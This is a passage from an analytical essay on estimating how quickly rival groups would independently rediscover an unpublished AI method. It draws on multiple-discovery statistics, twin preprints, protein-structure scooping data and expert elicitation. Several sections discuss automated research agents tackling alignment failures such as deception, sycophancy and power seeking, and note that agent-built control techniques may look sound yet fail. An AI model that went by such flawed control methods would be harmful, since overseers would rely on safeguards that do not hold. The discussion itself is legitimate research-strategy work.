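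The model also predicts the share of possible discoveries that nobody makes, which is 37 percent when μ is 1. No historical record can confirm this. Simonton simulated several versions of the process, including some in which researchers hear about each other's successes and failures. The versions produced the same distribution of multiples but different numbers of unmade discoveries. A good fit to known multiples is therefore weak evidence that the model correctly estimates the chance that everyone else will miss a method, which matters most when deciding whether to publish.

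The sociologists Augustine Brannigan and Richard Wanner proposed an alternative to the Poisson model in 1983. In the Poisson model, one discovery has no effect on the chance of another, whereas in theirs, a discovery makes further ones less likely because other researchers hear about it and stop looking. One of their papers that year is subtitled "A test of the communication theory" (listed in the history-of-science bibliography IsisCB).

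When a method is withheld, rivals keep looking for it because they haven't heard that it has been found. Suppose rivals would find a method at a rate of 0.125 a month, and a published discovery takes three months to become widely known. Historians would record a multiple discovery in 31 percent of cases. If the discoverer instead kept the method secret for two years, there would be a 95 percent chance that a rival found it independently in that time. The historical rate of multiple discoveries would therefore greatly understate how often others find a method that is kept secret, just as quick fixes hide later rediscoveries of software flaws.

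News may affect inventors less than this. When the US patent office began publishing applications after 18 months instead of waiting until it granted the patents, later applications that overlapped with pending ones fell by only 5 to 15 percent, according to Clancy. But many inventors don't search the patent record carefully, while AI researchers follow each other's work closely.

### A long tail of multiples

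In *Is Science Inevitable?*, Li, Lin and Wu (2025) found far more discoveries with many discoverers than the Poisson model predicts. If communication were the main thing missing from the model, there would be fewer than it predicts. From more than 40 million journal articles, they selected 12,564 papers that had at least 100 citations and had largely displaced the work they built on. They treated papers that displaced the same older paper as one multiple, and the number of papers per multiple had a long tail.

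The number of people who make the same discovery should have a long tail if some discoveries are much easier to make than others. Suppose half of all possible discoveries have an expected 0.1 discoverers and the other half have 1.9. The average is still 1, but the share of actual discoveries that are multiples rises from 42 to 60 percent. Five or more people make the same discovery six times as often as in the simple model, and the share of possible discoveries that nobody makes also rises, from 37 to 53 percent. An average rate therefore overstates the chance that someone will find a typical method. The team has to judge how many groups, if any, are close to finding its own method.

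### Does the citation measure find equivalent discoveries?

Li and colleagues identify displacement with the disruption index, or D-index. For each paper, they count later papers that cite it but none of its references (Ni), those that cite both (Nj), and those that cite only the references (Nk). The index is

D = (Ni − Nj) / (Ni + Nj + Nk)

A paper's disruption score is close to 1 when later researchers cite it and not the work that came before. Watson and Crick's 1953 paper on the structure of DNA scores 0.88, because it displaced an incorrect model by Linus Pauling and Robert Corey. Rosalind Franklin and Raymond Gosling rejected the same model that year, so the method groups them with Watson and Crick.

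Li and colleagues offer weak evidence that the index picks out work on the same problem. They report that highly disruptive papers share a field with their most-cited reference 62 percent of the time, compared with 1.5 percent if fields were assigned at random. But papers of every kind mostly cite work in their own field, so the 62 percent should be compared with the rate for ordinary papers. The fields are also so broad that two papers in molecular biology can both displace an older one and still report quite different discoveries.

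A more serious problem is that the index can miss obvious multiples. *Uncovering simultaneous breakthroughs with a robust measure of disruptiveness* (Kim, Kojaku and Ahn, 2025) shows that a single citation between two simultaneous papers can reverse their scores, because anyone who later cites both appears to be citing a paper together with its own reference. In 1974 two teams announced the same new particle, the J/ψ meson, in the same issue of a journal and cited each other. Their papers score −0.11 and −0.64, but would have scored 0.085 and 0.80 without those citations. Peter Higgs's 1964 paper falls from 0.28 to −0.27 because he cited François Englert and Robert Brout, who had reached the same result. Li and colleagues included only papers scoring above 0.2, so they would have left out papers like these.

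Kim and colleagues instead looked for pairs of papers from the same year that later researchers used in the most similar way. They checked 80 highly cited physics papers from these pairs by hand. In 34, the authors acknowledged an independent discovery of the same thing. Another 30 belonged to pairs in which the same authors had spread their findings over several publications, and the other 16 were not simultaneous discoveries. Even this improved measure was right about independent discovery less than half the time, so anyone using it still has to read the papers.

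The results are also harder to apply to AI because Li and colleagues left out conference papers, where AI researchers publish much of their best-known work. The 2017 paper that introduced the Transformer is on their list of breakthroughs chosen by scientists, but its D-index is only 0.03, well below their threshold.

The long tail seems more reliable than the measure, because Li and colleagues also found it in three sources that don't depend on citations: Merton's list, 1,434 cases that Simonton had collected, and 880 cases from the protein database. But all of these sources leave out discoveries that nobody made, so they don't support the paper's claim that breakthroughs are inevitable.

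It is hard to decide what counts as the same discovery, even without statistics. *Re-inventing Willis* traces repeated discoveries in probability theory and counts a rediscovery only if the later author used the same mathematical approach. Even under this strict rule, branching processes, which describe how family names or chain reactions spread and die out, were discovered in the 1840s and rediscovered six times over the next hundred years. The count would be higher under the looser test that suits an AI method.

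### AI research agents

AI agents that do research could change every part of the count. They can raise each group's output, let groups that lacked the skills work on the problem, and lead different groups towards the same ideas.

The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code* describes a scenario in which AI does much of the development work and 100-person companies do the work of 100,000 people. That wouldn't make a company a thousand times as likely to find a given method, since many of its agents would repeat each other's experiments. The slower parts of the work can also hold back the rest. According to The Decoder, human code review has already become the bottleneck at Anthropic. If agents do half the work behind a new method instantly and people do the other half at the old speed, a group's output only doubles. For the six groups, this would raise the rate to 0.25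 a month and cut the median wait to 2.8 months.

The best evidence on safety methods comes from Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026), in *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*. They set teams of five agents to work on ten known problems with language models, such as deception and sycophancy (the tendency to agree with users who are wrong). The agents shared a survey of earlier research. They proposed training methods, tested each on a small model for about half an hour, and posted the scores for the others to see.

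For seven of the problems, Chen and colleagues also collected ideas from 28 researchers with experience in AI safety, who had up to eight hours each. The agents beat the best human idea for every problem, after 6.4 hours on average. For three of the problems, no human idea made any progress without damaging the model's other abilities. For the other four, the agents took 8.6 hours to beat the best human idea. An agent cost about $4 an hour in model fees, and a researcher cost $150 an hour. The agents had large advantages because the researchers couldn't test and improve their ideas, and because the agents' result was the best of roughly 150 attempts.

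The agents weren't trying to reproduce the researchers' methods, but a rival wouldn't need to either. If a benchmark reliably measures what a method achieves, a rival with agents might find an equivalent method within days of starting to look. Most of the time to rediscovery would then pass before the rival starts looking.

The list may also need to include rivals without experienced safety researchers, if they can pay for the agents and computing power. Chen and colleagues started 30 runs from a human researcher's idea and let the agents choose their own direction in 30 others, and the two sets performed similarly. Published work still helped the agents, which achieved 29.4 percent of the possible improvement with a literature survey and 20.7 percent without it in single test runs on sycophancy.

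In another experiment, an agent based on Claude Sonnet 5 tried to improve an early version of the stronger Claude Opus 4.8. It had about 60 hours and could change only the training data. On a test covering all ten problems, the agent's version scored 65 percent, while the released model, after Anthropic's full alignment training, scored 72 percent. This is the closest anyone has come to measuring how quickly an agent could match a company's own safety training. The result probably overstates the agent's ability, because the agent was optimising for this test and started from a model that had already had some alignment training.

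Agents also tend to converge on similar methods. In Chen and colleagues' experiments, 98 percent of the methods for reducing sycophancy trained the model on its own non-sycophantic answers, and 95 percent of those for reducing power seeking used preference optimisation, which trains a model to favour the better of two answers. These families are broad, so two methods in the same one need not be equivalent. The agents also read the same survey and could see each other's results, so the convergence may not come from the underlying model alone.

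When groups converge on one family of methods, they become more likely to rediscover a method in that family and less likely to rediscover one outside it. Suppose the six groups rely on agents, and 95 percent of their 1.5 methods a month belong to one family, leaving 0.075 a month outside it. If the team's method is also outside the family, the median wait for a rediscovery is at least nine months, even if all of those outside methods are equivalent to the team's. A rival can shorten the wait by asking its agents for unusual ideas. When Chen and colleagues accepted only proposals that a language model judged novel, the winning methods became more original and did at least as well on the main benchmarks, though results on a separate test were mixed.

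If agents keep improving, the rediscovery rate will rise while the team waits. Suppose it starts at 0.05 a month and doubles every year. The chance that nobody has found the method after t months is then

S(t) = exp[−0.05 × (12/ln 2) × (2^(t/12) − 1)]

The median wait is 10.2 months, compared with 13.9 at a constant rate of 0.05 per month. The chance that nobody has found the method after two years is 7 percent instead of 30. Over that period, publishing at once would bring the first rival's use forward by an average of 11.1 months instead of 14.0, before any absorption lag. The same agents might also produce a replacement sooner, which would reduce the acceleration further.

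Nobody has measured how fast the rate is growing, and the growth may differ between methods. Rivals can check a training saving by comparing costs, so their agents can test many ideas for cheaper training. It is harder to measure how well a control technique works. *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (2026) argues that alignment research involves many tasks that people can't supervise well, and that automated work on them may contain systematic errors that both people and agents miss. A rival's agents might therefore produce a control technique that looks equivalent but fails when it is needed.

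The growth assumption has little effect on the estimated wait for the saving. At a starting rate of 0.125 a month, yearly doubling shortens the median wait only from 5.5 to 4.8 months, because a rival will probably find the saving before the rate has grown much. For the control technique, suppose the team counts two groups that each produce a relevant method every six months, and each method has a 1-in-20 chance of being equivalent to the team's. The rate is then 0.017 a month and the median wait is 42 months, which yearly doubling would cut to 21. The assumption therefore matters most for the control technique, where there is the least evidence that agents can do the work.

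## What concurrent preprints reveal

Recent papers give the team some evidence of how often groups working on similar problems produce methods that would do the same job, which a count of those groups doesn't show. If outside groups post partial versions of the team's method while the team is still writing it up, others are evidently close. The team can also check how many of the methods already public in its subfield had an independent twin, meaning a paper that reports an equivalent method from people who hadn't seen the first.

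### Searching for twins

The search should start from a plain description of what each part of the method achieves, because other groups will have chosen different names for it. The team can also pick the few papers that prompted its own idea and go through everything from the past year that cites them, which can turn up related papers whatever terms they use.

Besides preprint servers, concurrent work can appear on forums, where safety researchers often post early results, and in conference archives, which hold work that never came out elsewhere. The International Conference on Learning Representations (ICLR) releases every submission after its decisions, including rejected and withdrawn ones. NeurIPS (2026), another large machine learning conference, releases a rejected paper only if its authors choose. ICLR's archive is therefore the better place to find attempts that failed review.

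Every paper submitted to ICLR 2027 was finished by the 16 September 2026 deadline, which gives a latest date for each method. Two submissions with the same method are probably independent unless one group had already posted a preprint or given a talk. A team member who finds the same method in a submission while reviewing for NeurIPS can't report it, since reviewers must keep submissions confidential. The team's own search should stay private too, because a detailed query to an outside service reveals the method to whoever runs it.

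### Two pairs from safety research

The best-known twins in interpretability research appeared in 2023. Both papers deal with neurons that respond to unrelated things. Bricken, Templeton and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Monosemanticity*, describe a neuron in a small language model that reacts to academic citations, English dialogue, web requests and Korean text. A sparse autoencoder replaces such neurons with a larger set of features that are easier to interpret. It approximates each list of neuron activations x as

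x ≈ b + Σ fᵢ(x) dᵢ

where dᵢ is the direction that represents feature i, fᵢ(x) is how active the feature is, and b is a constant. Training penalises errors in the approximation and also penalises feature activity, so only a few features are active at once.

Hoagy Cunningham and four colleagues posted a preprint on this technique on 15 September 2023. The conference version is *Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models* (Huben, Cunningham and colleagues, 2024). Bricken and colleagues at Anthropic published 19 days later, on 4 October 2023. Cunningham's team used two existing language models and studied the residual stream, which carries information from layer to layer. Anthropic trained its own one-layer model and studied a block of 512 neurons. The methods are equivalent for someone who wants to read a model's features, but under a strict test that required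 both teams to study the same part of the network, they would not count as a match.

The two groups' independence is harder to judge. Anthropic's *Toy Models of Superposition*, published in September 2022, named dictionary learning, the family of techniques that includes sparse autoencoders, as one of three ways to find such features. That December, Lee Sharkey, Dan Braun and Beren Millidge posted an interim report on sparse autoencoders, and Sharkey later co-wrote the Cunningham paper. Bricken and colleagues credit the interim reports with investigating the approach independently, and call their own approach similar to Sharkey's. A member of Cunningham's team believed both groups were pleasantly surprised to find the other working along similar lines. The groups therefore probably ran their experiments separately, but from shared starting points.

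The 19-day gap shows only how closely the two groups finished. About a year passed between *Toy Models* and either paper, and Anthropic spent part of it trying to train models without the problem, an approach it eventually abandoned. That year is a better guide to how long capable groups need once someone has published the goal and a promising route. One reader concluded from the two papers that no single team was critical, so slowing the research would mean stopping every team. This is plausible after *Toy Models* came out, but if Anthropic hadn't published it, there might have been no concurrent papers in 2023.

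A closer match came on 8 October 2025, when two groups (Tan, Woodruff and colleagues; Wichers, Ebtekar and colleagues) announced the same technique in separate papers, both titled *Inoculation Prompting*. The technique is a way to stop a model from picking up a bad habit from its training data. If the data contain code that cheats on tests, the developer adds an instruction to cheat to each example, and the model then tends to cheat less when the instruction is absent. The papers overlap almost completely, and each group had the method before it knew of the other. They learned of each other too late to merge their projects, so they agreed on a common name and a joint release. Because they chose the release date together, the gap of zero days doesn't show how much earlier one group had the method than the other.

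A pair of papers still counts if both started from the same public work, because rivals can read that work too. But a shared starting point suggests that the rate is temporarily high, as it was for DeepSeek-R1 and Kimi k1.5 after OpenAI announced o1. A pair shouldn't count if one group got the idea from the other, or from the team itself through a talk or a departing employee. NeurIPS requires authors to cite any paper that influenced them as prior work, so calling another paper "concurrent" amounts to claiming independence. Authors have an obvious reason to claim this, so it is useful to check for shared co-authors and look at the acknowledgements and the dates of early code. Asking the authors when they first had a working version is often better.

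### From two papers to a monthly rate

Suppose the team in the running example takes four months to prepare its paper. During that time, two independent groups each post a paper on a method that achieves part of the training saving. The team could then estimate a rate of 0.5 such papers a month.

The rate is very uncertain. If papers arrive independently at a constant rate, as in the Poisson models of multiples, a rate of about 0.06 a month would produce two or more papers in four months 2.5 percent of the time, and a rate of about 1.8 a month would produce two or fewer 2.5 percent of the time. The 95 percent interval is therefore 0.06 to 1.8 papers a month, so the median wait for the next such paper could be from 12 days to 11 months. Over a 24-month window with no absorption lag, the same interval gives an acceleration of 0.6 to 13 months.

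These rates are for partial versions of the method. If one in five papers of this kind would deliver the whole saving, the rediscovery rate is 0.1 a month. The interval is 0.012 to 0.36 a month, not including uncertainty about the one-in-five figure. A preprint that fully matched the method would instead count as another group's publication, which reduces the acceleration from the team's own paper.

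The team can learn even less from an empty search than it might expect. At a rate of 0.75 papers a month, there is a 5 percent chance of seeing none in four months, so an empty four-month search rules out only higher rates with 95 percent confidence. Ruling out a rate of 0.1 a month with the same confidence would take 30 months without a paper.

Pooling several methods narrows the interval. The team could list 12 recent methods in its subfield and estimate, for each, when the first group had a working version and when it published. If that period averages four months, the 12 methods provide 48 months of observation. The team would count every independent paper from another group that had a working version before the first group published, even if the other group's paper appeared later. Three such papers would give a rate of 0.06 a month, with an interval from 0.013 to 0.18. The team should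 choose the 12 methods before checking which had more than one discoverer, and should not choose them by fame. Clancy reports that papers on proteins with more than one discoverer received 26 citations over five years, against 17 for the rest, so a list of famous methods would include too many with more than one discoverer.

Preprints also appear later than the ideas they describe, so some groups may already have a method that no search can find. If groups reach the method at a rate of 0.1 a month and take four months to write it up, an average of 0.4 groups are writing it up at any moment, and there is a 33 percent chance that at least one is.

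### Why the gaps between twins look short

Publishing a method prevents some later rediscoveries from being recorded, as quickly fixing a software flaw does. Other groups working on the method cite the paper, change course or stop. The concurrent preprints that still appear are mostly from groups that were nearly finished, so they make rediscovery look fast.

To calculate how strong this effect can be, suppose a second group publishes only if it reaches the method within four months of the first, and otherwise gives up after reading the first group's paper.

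| True rediscovery rate per month | True average wait | Share of methods with a twin | Average gap between twins |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 100 months | 4% | 2.0 months |
| 0.05 | 20 months | 18% | 1.9 months |
| 0.1 | 10 months | 33% | 1.9 months |
| 0.5 | 2 months | 86% | 1.4 months |

The average gap between twin preprints hardly changes when the true wait for a rediscovery falls from 100 months to 10. Someone who saw twins two months apart and inferred a rate of 0.5 rediscoveries a month could therefore be wrong by a factor of 50. The share of methods with a twin does change with the rate, so the team needs to count the methods without a twin as carefully as those with one.

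Competition shortens the gaps further. Kellogg Insight (2025) reports that scientists working on the most sought-after protein structures submitted their findings two months faster than those working on less important ones, and that their work was of lower quality. An AI group that hears of a rival's forthcoming paper may likewise post a half-finished version of its own the same week.

### How often scientists get scooped

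The best measurement of twins comes from structural biology, where researchers work out the three-dimensional shapes of proteins. *Scooped! Estimating Rewards for Priority in Science* (Hill and Stein, 2025) uses the Protein Data Bank, the shared database behind the 2.9 percent figure in Clancy's review. This database solves several of the problems above. Journals require researchers to deposit a structure there before publication. The database keeps each deposit hidden until its release, usually two to six months later, and groups structures by molecular similarity. If two teams deposit the same structure before either deposit is released, neither can have copied from the other's deposit.

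Between 1999 and 2017, Hill and Stein found 1,611 such races, involving 3,279 of 67,297 projects, or 5 percent. The chance that a competitor would publish first between submission and publication was 3 percent. If that period averages four months, the monthly rate is about 0.008, which gives a 17 percent chance of rediscovery within two years.

This is about four times the rate in the earlier calculation based on Clancy's review, which spread a similar percentage over a full year of work. At the higher rate, the chance that nobody repeats a discovery within 20 years would be 16 percent, instead of more than half. But this rate is an average, and competition varies widely. According to Clancy, the most popular group of similar proteins attracts almost 50 times as many submissions as the median one, so 16 percent is probably too low for a typical protein and much too high for a famous one.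 Clancy makes a similar point about important ideas. If the chance of being scooped on one is 10 percent a year, the chance that nobody finds it in 20 years is only 12 percent.

Hill and Stein also provide direct evidence of censoring. They note that scientists often abandon scooped projects, which then leave no trace in publication data. In a separate sample, they identified teams that had run their first experiments but not yet deposited a structure when a competitor published. These teams took 1.4 years longer to get from experiment to deposit than teams scooped after depositing. They also added more structures, wrote more about what the protein does, and often built on the competitor's result. A later reader could easily mistake such a paper for follow-up work and not realize that the team was already working on the same problem when the competitor published.

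Teams that had already deposited, by contrast, went on to publish 85 percent of their scooped projects, and the losing paper received 21 percent fewer citations than it would have as the winner. That is a moderate loss, so most groups that are nearly finished have good reason to carry on. The 822 structural biologists whom Hill and Stein surveyed were more pessimistic, putting the chance of being scooped at 27 percent, nine times the measured figure, and the loss of citations at 59 percent.

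Like the figures for software flaws, the protein figures probably understate the rediscovery rate for a method that makes training cheaper, because a protein has only one correct structure while rivals can cut training costs in many ways. They may overstate the rate for an unusual control technique, because structural biologists often know which proteins are worth solving.

Other fields have less complete records. Bikard developed an algorithm to find twin discoveries. Clancy explains that it looks for pairs of papers that later authors repeatedly cite together inside the same brackets. It found 10,927 pairs in PubMed, a database of 29.3 million biomedical papers. The paired papers have similar texts and often appeared back to back in the same journal issue, which is one way editors acknowledge a joint discovery.

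We can't estimate how common twins are by dividing one number by the other, which gives well under 0.1 percent. The algorithm can recognise a pair only if each paper has at least five citations and enough of the papers citing both are available in full, and Clancy doesn't know how many of the 29.3 million qualify. The technique could help an AI team find twins of methods that are a few years old, but not of last month's preprint, because nobody has cited it yet.

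A study of evolutionary medicine by Painter and colleagues, also in Clancy's review, tracked technical terms new to the field. Of the 3,488 terms that appeared between 2007 and 2011 and remained in use, 197 (5.6 percent) were introduced by more than one paper in the same year. Some of those papers shared an author, so Clancy thinks the true figure is closer to 2 or 3 percent. In AI, counting shared terms could instead underestimate rediscovery, because two groups that invent the same method usually give it different names.

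People have long disagreed about what counts as a twin. According to INSEAD Knowledge, critics attacked Ogburn and Thomas's 1922 list of multiples for being imprecise on this point.

### Conference rules on contemporaneous work

Conferences have to decide when a paper no longer counts as novel because someone else's came out first. Their rules affect how many second papers get published, and so how many pairs of concurrent papers a search can find.

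ICLR treats a paper as contemporaneous if a peer-reviewed venue published it within the two months before the submission deadline. For the 2026 conference, that meant papers published on or after 24 July 2025. Authors don't have to compare their work with papers that exist only as preprints, however old, although ICLR strongly encourages them to cite any they know of. For the 2025 conference, the window was four months, though the dates in ICLR's example were only three months apart.

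NeurIPS is stricter about preprints, which it counts the same way as published papers. Its 2026 rule treats papers that appeared online after 1 March 2026 as contemporaneous. Reviewers generally can't reject a submission because of a contemporaneous paper, but authors should still cite it and compare results where feasible. Very similar submissions get extra scrutiny for plagiarism and missing credit.

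These rules are about credit, and they are poor tests of independence. Under ICLR's rule, a group could read a preprint in January, submit something similar in September, and have no duty to compare the two. A team that counted every such paper as an independent rediscovery would overestimate the rediscovery rate. The NeurIPS cut-off can cause an underestimate, because a paper from February 2026 falls outside the window even if its authors and a later group worked separately. Deadlines also bunch preprints together, so two papers may appear in the same fortnight more because of the conference calendar than because their authors were racing to publish.

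### When companies don't publish

Anyone who estimates from preprints assumes that groups with the method will write about it. Companies increasingly publish late or not at all. The Financial Times reported in April 2025 that Google DeepMind had introduced a six-month embargo on "strategic" papers about generative AI, and that researchers often had to convince several colleagues before they could publish. Even before the embargo, DeepMind had waited a year to publish Gopher.

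If a paper takes four months to write and is then embargoed for six, it appears ten months after the method works. At a rate of 0.1 discoveries a month, an average of one other group would have the method but not yet have published it. The chance of at least one such group would be 63 percent, compared with 33 percent without the embargo. This assumes that every group follows the same embargo policy, but universities do not.

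Some results are never published, which weakens the evidence from silence much more. Suppose the team thinks there is a 30 percent chance that a rival already has the method. If the rival would have published by now in 80 percent of such cases, its silence lowers the chance to 8 percent. If it would have published in only 20 percent, silence lowers the chance to 26 percent. A team should therefore check how often each rival has recently published comparable work before treating an empty search as reassuring. A company has a commercial reason to keep training savings secret, while publishing a safety technique may bring it credit.

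Like AI companies, structural biologists are secretive, and 80 percent of those Hill and Stein surveyed said they rarely or never circulate findings before journal publication. But their journals require them to deposit results in an archive that records the date, and AI companies have no such requirement. A preprint describing much the same method is still strong evidence of what a company that hasn't published could have found. If a university group with a small budget has found most of the method, a rival with more staff and computing power could probably have found it too.

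## Asking experts and language models

A team can ask researchers who follow the field closely how soon a rival would find its method. These researchers know things that a search for preprints would miss, such as which laboratory has just hired three people to work on training costs, or which approach several groups tried last year and dropped. However, a question precise enough to get an answer that can be checked can also reveal the method.

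### Wording the question

Two experts can both say yes to "Would someone have done it soon?" when one means any university group within three years and the other means a leading company by the spring. A better question about the training saving in the running example would be:

> Assume that our team never publishes, announces or shares its work. By what date will at least one of companies A to E have released a model trained with a single new technique that cuts the cost of reaching a given performance by at least 15 percent? Give the dates by which you think the chance is 10, 50 and 90 percent.

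This question specifies who the rivals are, what counts as equivalent and at what stage, and excludes the team's own publication. The control technique needs a separate question with its own threshold. Experts should be able to answer "never" for the last date, since they may think rivals have less than a 90 percent chance of ever finding an unusual method.

The three dates are when the survival curve falls to 0.9, 0.5 and 0.1. Suppose two experts agree on 2 months for the first date and 12 months for the second, but one gives 40 months for the third and the other gives 120. If the rediscovery rate is constant between dates, their answers imply accelerations of 13 and 14 months over a 24-month useful window, and 17 and 26 months over a 60-month window. The third date, by which rediscovery is 90 percent likely, therefore matters mainly for methods with long useful lives.

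If an expert assumes a constant rate of rediscovery, their 90 percent date will be about 22 times as far away as their 10 percent date. A much larger ratio suggests the expert thinks the method could be either easy or very hard to find. A much smaller one suggests they expect rediscovery around a particular event, such as a rival's next model release.

If the team withholds the method, it can later compare the forecasts with what happened. If the forecasts are well calibrated, then over many such questions rivals will have found about a tenth of the methods by the dates given a 10 percent chance, and about half by the dates given a 50 percent chance. Once a method is published, the team can no longer check when rivals would have found it on their own, so it should also ask a few questions whose answers will become known whether or not it publishes.

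### Cooke's classical model

Roger Cooke's classical model gives more weight to experts who have shown that they know how uncertain they are. Each expert answers the question of interest and a set of calibration questions from their own field, whose answers the organisers know or will soon learn. For each question, the expert gives a median and a range that should contain the true answer 90 percent of the time.

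The model scores each expert's answers for statistical accuracy, which is high if the truth falls inside and outside the ranges about as often as it should, and for informativeness, which is high if the ranges are narrow. The product of the two scores determines the expert's weight, so an expert can't earn a high weight by giving narrow ranges that are usually wrong or ranges too wide to be useful.

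Cooke, Marti and Mazzuchi (2020), in *Expert forecasting with and without uncertainty quantification and weighting*, tested the model on 49 studies with 530 experts and 580 calibration questions. They used about 80 percent of each study's questions to set the experts' weights and the rest to check them. Weighting experts by performance beat weighting them equally in 42 of the studies. Cooke invented the method, and earlier tests of this kind gave uneven results, but this result would be very unlikely if the weights made no difference.

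Even when a team weights experts equally, how it combines their answers affects accuracy. Averaging the experts' medians, the common shortcut, produced errors 1.46 times as large as combining their full probability distributions with equal weights, and 1.65 times as large as the best performance-weighted combination. The errors of that best combination were therefore about 39 percent smaller than those of the shortcut, a difference Cooke and colleagues call a 65 percent improvement. In one study, 48 experts estimated how many of 11,277 ground beef samples had tested positive for salmonella. The true number was 200. The average of the experts' medians was 533, while the medians of the combined distributions were close to 200.

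A team combining experts' forecasts should average their probabilities for each date rather than the dates themselves. Averaging dates is especially misleading for rediscovery. If one expert's median is 6 months and another's is 60, the average is 33 months. But if each expert assumes a constant rate of rediscovery, averaging their probabilities for each date gives a median of 15.6 months.

Hanea and Nane call the method "fairly demanding" in *An in-depth perspective on the Classical Model*. The 49 studies used about 12 calibration questions each, and good ones about rediscovery are hard to find. Twin papers are the obvious source, but the gaps between twins are misleadingly short, so questions drawn only from them would reward experts who always expect a short wait. The team should also include questions about older methods that nobody matched for years.

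### The IDEA protocol

The IDEA protocol (investigate, discuss, estimate, aggregate) needs less preparation. Each participant studies the evidence and privately gives a lower bound, an upper bound and a best estimate. The group then discusses why their estimates differ, everyone revises their numbers in private, and the organiser combines them mathematically. For a rediscovery date, participants could first give the date by which they think rediscovery is 10 percent likely, then the 90 percent date, and then the median, so that the median doesn't anchor the range.

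Participants don't have to agree with the group. *Bioengineering horizon scan 2020*, which used the protocol to rank emerging issues, kept scores anonymous in both rounds to limit peer pressure. A participant who knows that a rival has disbanded its training efficiency team can still tell the others during the discussion. The organiser has reason not to rely on whoever sounds most certain, because *Predicting and reasoning about replicability using structured groups* cites evidence that more confident people are no more accurate on average.

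The protocol has a reasonable record, though much of the evidence comes from people who developed it. The horizon scan reports that it did well against prediction markets in early studies. In *Reimagining peer review as an expert elicitation process*, several of the protocol's developers say it has helped groups predict accurately which research findings will replicate. Whether a published finding will replicate is a better-defined question than when a company will have an idea. Participants judging replication can also read the paper, whereas a team asking about its own secret method may not be able to show them anything.

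### Asking without giving the method away

No published study seems to address how to ask about rediscovery without causing it. A team has three main options, and each biases the answers differently.

The question can describe the problem without revealing the method, as the question about training costs does. This suits the cost saving because everyone already wants cheaper training, so the question reveals little. But experts who don't know that a solution exists may overestimate the problem's difficulty and give dates that are too late. A very specific threshold might also make them suspect that someone has reached it. For the control technique, the problem itself may be the secret if nobody else has thought of it.

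The team can instead describe the method alongside several decoys and ask for a date for each. This gets an opinion on the actual method, but the decoys have to be good enough that an expert can't pick out the one that works. Decoys offer real protection only when each test takes a lot of time or compute, because otherwise a rival who hears about ten methods can test all ten. In the experiments with automated safety researchers, testing a training method on a small model took about half an hour.

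Decoys also make the estimated dates too late, because the experts don't know which methods work. If an expert thinks a method has a 50 percent chance of working, and that a rival would have a 70 percent chance of finding a working version within two years, the expert will report 35 percent. The team knows that the method works, so it needs the 70 percent figure, which it can get by asking for the two probabilities separately. The choice of decoys can also distort the answers, since the real method will seem obvious next to nine strange ones.

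The safest option is to ask only people who already know the method. Their estimates may be too early, because a solution tends to look obvious once explained, or too late, because inventors like to think their work was hard. Colleagues who want credit for a paper have a reason to say that others would have found the method anyway. Views on openness, which differ widely among interpretability researchers, may also affect the answers. The group is usually small, and its members have heard the same rumours about rivals.

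One way to reduce these biases is to ask colleagues who are about to join the project about the problem, then ask again after they learn the method. If the median estimate falls from three years to six months, the first is probably too long because they didn't know the solution, and the second too short because of hindsight, so a date between them would be sensible. In the running example, the team could ask outsiders about training costs and save questions about control for people it already planned to brief.

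### How well experts forecast AI research

The Forecasting Research Institute has compared experts' predictions about AI with what happened. In late 2025, it asked its panel to predict the best AI score on the hard problems in LiveCodeBench Pro, a programming test. The institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* (2026) reports that the median expert predicted 14 percent in 2026 and 33 percent by the end of 2030. OpenAI's GPT-5.2 scored 33 percent soon after the survey closed. The institute concluded that the median expert was substantially underestimating progress.

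The miss is less dramatic than it looks because the hard set had only 15 problems, according to a comment on the article, so GPT-5.2 had solved five. The best earlier models had solved one each, but together they had solved three different problems. A forecaster could reasonably have expected slower progress and still been proved wrong by a few lucky solutions.

However, the same pattern appears over a longer period. In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute ran a tournament with 169 people, including domain experts and "superforecasters", who have strong records on other questions. The institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* covers the 38 questions that had resolved by mid-2025 and finds the two groups about equally accurate overall. But its *What did forecasters get right and wrong* reports that both groups underestimated AI scores on tests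 of mathematics, general knowledge and reading, the superforecasters more than the experts. Adding superforecasters to a panel of AI researchers may therefore not correct the underestimate.

If experts underestimate how quickly the whole field improves, they may also underestimate how quickly rivals will find a particular method. New ideas help raise test scores, and better models help researchers look for more ideas. But scores can also rise without a new method. The finding is a good reason to test earlier dates than the experts give, but it doesn't justify assuming that every date is too late by the same factor.

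Faster progress also shortens the method's useful window, because a replacement arrives sooner. If the experts' median is 24 months and the useful window is 24 months, a constant rediscovery rate gives an acceleration of 17.3 months. Halving only the median lowers this to 13.0 months. If everything in the field happens twice as fast as the experts expect, both the median and the window halve, and the acceleration falls to 8.7 months.

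Experts also struggle to predict which research ideas will work. In *Predicting Empirical AI Research Outcomes with Language Models*, Wen, Si and colleagues (2025) asked 25 specialists in language processing which idea in each of 45 pairs had done better in experiments. Five specialists judged each pair, and most of them had published on its topic. Their majority vote was right 48.9 percent of the time, about the same as guessing, even though individuals agreed with the majority 75 percent of the time. A panel's agreement that no rival would pursue a method is therefore only weak evidence that none will.

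### Language models as forecasters

Wen and colleagues tested whether a language model could do better. They took pairs of competing ideas and their results from conference papers, and counted an idea as the winner if it did better on most of at least three tests. They trained OpenAI's GPT-4.1 on 6,000 pairs and evaluated it on 1,585 others. At least one idea in each evaluation pair was newer than the model's training data. The system could search for papers, but only those published before the training data's cutoff date.

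The trained system chose correctly in 77 percent of the test pairs. On the 45 pairs given to specialists, it got 29 right (64.4 percent) and the specialists got 22. The gap is small enough that chance could explain part of it. The system also scored 63.6 percent on 33 comparisons involving unpublished ideas, whose results it could not have memorised, but random guessing would do that well fairly often.

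Without the training, GPT-4.1 scored about 52 percent, and the reasoning models o1 and o3 did about as well or slightly better. Wen and colleagues describe this as random guessing, which may be too harsh, because they asked about each pair twice, with the order reversed, and counted inconsistent answers as wrong. A model that guessed at random each time would have scored only 25 percent. *Teaching Language Models to Forecast Research Success Through Comparative Idea Evaluation* (2026) later found that small trained models could match or beat the leading general models at a similar task, so this kind of forecasting may soon take little compute.

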